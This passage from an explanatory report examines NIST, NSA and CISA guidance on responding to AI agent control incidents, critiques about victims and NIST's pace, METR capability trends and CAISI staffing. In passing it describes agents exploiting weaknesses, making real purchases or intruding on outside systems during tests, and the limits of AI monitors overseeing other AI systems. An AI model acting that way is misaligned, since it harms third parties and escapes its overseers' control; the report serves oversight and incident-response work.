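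The word "significant" keeps trivial mistakes, such as a meeting booked on the wrong day, from counting as incidents. But the guidance leaves a common severity score to future work and has organizations set their own criteria until then. Two developers with the same kind of failure could therefore report different numbers of incidents, which would make any national count unreliable.

#### The five stages

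The ten practices fall into five stages. The last column of this table shows what they could mean if nobody had noticed the mistake with the order form and the agent had bought real goods.

| Stage | Practices | What the developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Set up technical controls, and get the organization and its staff ready to respond | Define the agent's task, decide what counts as an incident and hold drills |
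| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitoring systems | Notice that the orders are real |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyze evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity | Save the agent's records and stop the test |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before restarting the agent | Correct the test environment and have someone else check it |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly | Call the supplier, tell the government and publish the lesson |

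Most of this is ordinary incident response, and the agencies built it on NIST's existing cybersecurity guides. They add that developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. A mistake that might go unnoticed for years in ordinary software could therefore matter within hours in a test.

Johnson highlights the recommendations that executives be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks, and that developers work with independent auditors. Critics say that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established security firms. The critics have a point that security firms have more experience responding to attacks, but those firms may know little about why a model did something nobody asked for, so a developer would probably need both kinds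 of expertise.

The guidance also warns developers not to rely only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that this had become normal practice because tests produce more data than researchers can read. In practice, then, the warning means that people should review the AI monitor's alarms and a sample of the remaining data, and that fixed controls should still work when the monitor misses something.

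#### Does the guidance neglect victims?

In December, Ariel Parnes (2026) argued in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which helps businesses detect and respond to attacks on their cloud services. Mitiga could gain customers if businesses feel exposed, but that doesn't make the criticism wrong.

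In their guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA include coordinating with affected parties among the ten practices, and they tell developers to create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. They also explain that an agent's control incident can cause a cybersecurity incident at another company. That company can already use NIST's general incident response guide, SP 800-61, to restore its systems.

Even so, Parnes is right that developers have the power. The advice is mainly for them, and because it is voluntary, it gives victims no right to a warning, the agent's records or compensation. A reporting channel also helps only if the victim knows which developer to contact. An online shop that finds an intruder in its customer database may not know it was an agent in another company's test. The developer may have the only records that would show this, and it has reasons to keep quiet.

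CISA could help by matching reports from developers with reports from victims. A developer might report that an agent had reached an unknown outside system on Tuesday, and a shop might report a break-in from the same day. This would still depend on developers reporting, which is why the Future of Life Institute argues that reports should be mandatory when the harm is serious.

NIST's November report on its incident workshop may lead to further work here. The areas NIST lists for the future are updating SP 800-61, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Outside victims belong to none of those three groups, so NIST would have to add them to answer Parnes.

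### The case that NIST is too slow

Two days after the launch, Gary Phipps of Helmet Security, a startup that secures AI agents, criticized NIST's pace in CSO Online's *US dominance of agentic AI at the heart of new NIST initiative* (2026). He pointed out that NIST took about two years to produce its AI Risk Management Framework, and that generative AI took off in the meantime. For agents, he said, NIST was again offering requests for information and meetings. He also doubted that standards could secure American dominance, arguing that they follow dominance rather than create it.

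The dates support Phipps's first point. Congress told NIST to write the framework in January 2021, and NIST published it in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The supplement on generative AI followed in July 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release. International standards take even longer, about three years for a typical ISO project.

Agents are improving much faster than that. METR measures progress by the length of software task a model can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

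If *d* is the doubling time, the length of task grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over a period *t*. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, that gives:

| Period | Length | Growth at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comment period for the January request | 2 months | About 1.5 times |
| From the launch to early December 2026 | 9.6 months | About 6 times |
| Writing the AI Risk Management Framework | 24 months | About 100 times |
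| A typical ISO project | 36 months | About 1,000 times |

The last two rows are not forecasts, because the trend could slow down or speed up. METR's tasks are also largely software work. A model that completes half of its 27-hour tasks fails the other half, so the figures don't show that companies can leave it unsupervised for a day. But they show why a committee can't assume that the agents it studies at the start will resemble the ones people use when it finishes.

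#### What an early standard can get wrong

TechNet and other trade associations reply that a standard written too early can keep companies using a poor design. For example, the first version of IEEE's Wi-Fi standard, from 1997, included an encryption method called WEP. In 2001 researchers published a practical way to recover its keys, but IEEE didn't finish a full replacement until 2004. Much of the existing equipment couldn't run the new encryption, so many people kept using networks that a stranger could break into.

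A change to one agent protocol is a smaller example. The July version of the Model Context Protocol dropped sessions. If a NIST guideline published in the spring had required them, companies would have had to choose between following the guideline and using the new version.

WEP also supports Phipps, because replacing it slowly did as much damage as the early mistake. So an agency that publishes early has to be able to correct itself quickly. NIST already does something like this with its taxonomy of attacks, which has a 2025 edition and a 2026 draft. Researchers can add a new attack without reopening every definition.

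#### Which parts can't wait

How quickly guidance goes out of date depends on its content. Barring agents from approving their own payments, giving each agent separate credentials, and keeping logs that agents can't change will make as much sense when agents are much more capable. NIST could recommend these measures now without choosing a protocol.

Tests go out of date much faster. CAISI found in its 2025 hijacking experiments that a good score against known attacks means little once researchers write new ones, so a certificate based on a fixed list of attacks could be misleading within months. Rules about human approval can also become less effective as agents improve. A manager can check an hour of an agent's work fairly easily, but may only skim the result of a task that would have taken a person three days.

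Some questions do need a slow process. Agents from different companies can't prove their identities to one another unless the companies agree on a method, and NIST can't create that agreement by publishing a guideline. If NIST picked a method first, few companies might use it. Until they agree, a business can limit what unknown agents may do on its systems.

The October guidance is the best evidence that the government can move quickly. The three agencies published it within a few months of the summer's incidents because they could write it themselves, without a committee of companies approving each sentence. The guidance has gaps, such as the missing severity score, but developers can use the rest while the agencies work on those gaps. NIST could do the same for businesses that deploy agents by publishing a short list of basic controls and revising it every few months. The agent overlays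 could still become that list.

### CAISI's people and money

Neither NIST's launch notice nor its web page for the initiative gives a budget, a staff count or the name of the person in charge. For fiscal 2024, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. That figure is too old to show CAISI's current funding, but it gives an idea of the scale.

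At the center, Bergman heads applied systems and Ben Edelman leads work on agent security. Edelman and Maia Hamin wrote NIST AI 800-5 with three others, and Hamin also worked on the hijacking competition's paper and the draft taxonomy of attacks. On identity, Booth and Fisher helped write the concept paper, and each has since written for NIST's series of posts on agent identity. These overlaps suggest that NIST relies heavily on a few specialists, though they don't show how many people work on agents.

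The center also evaluates foreign models, helped write the October guidance, and in November issued a draft on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities. If the same specialists do much of this work, an urgent project such as the October guidance will delay the others. More staff would help with overlays and product comparisons, which NIST can produce itself, but would do much less to speed up standards that depend on companies agreeing.
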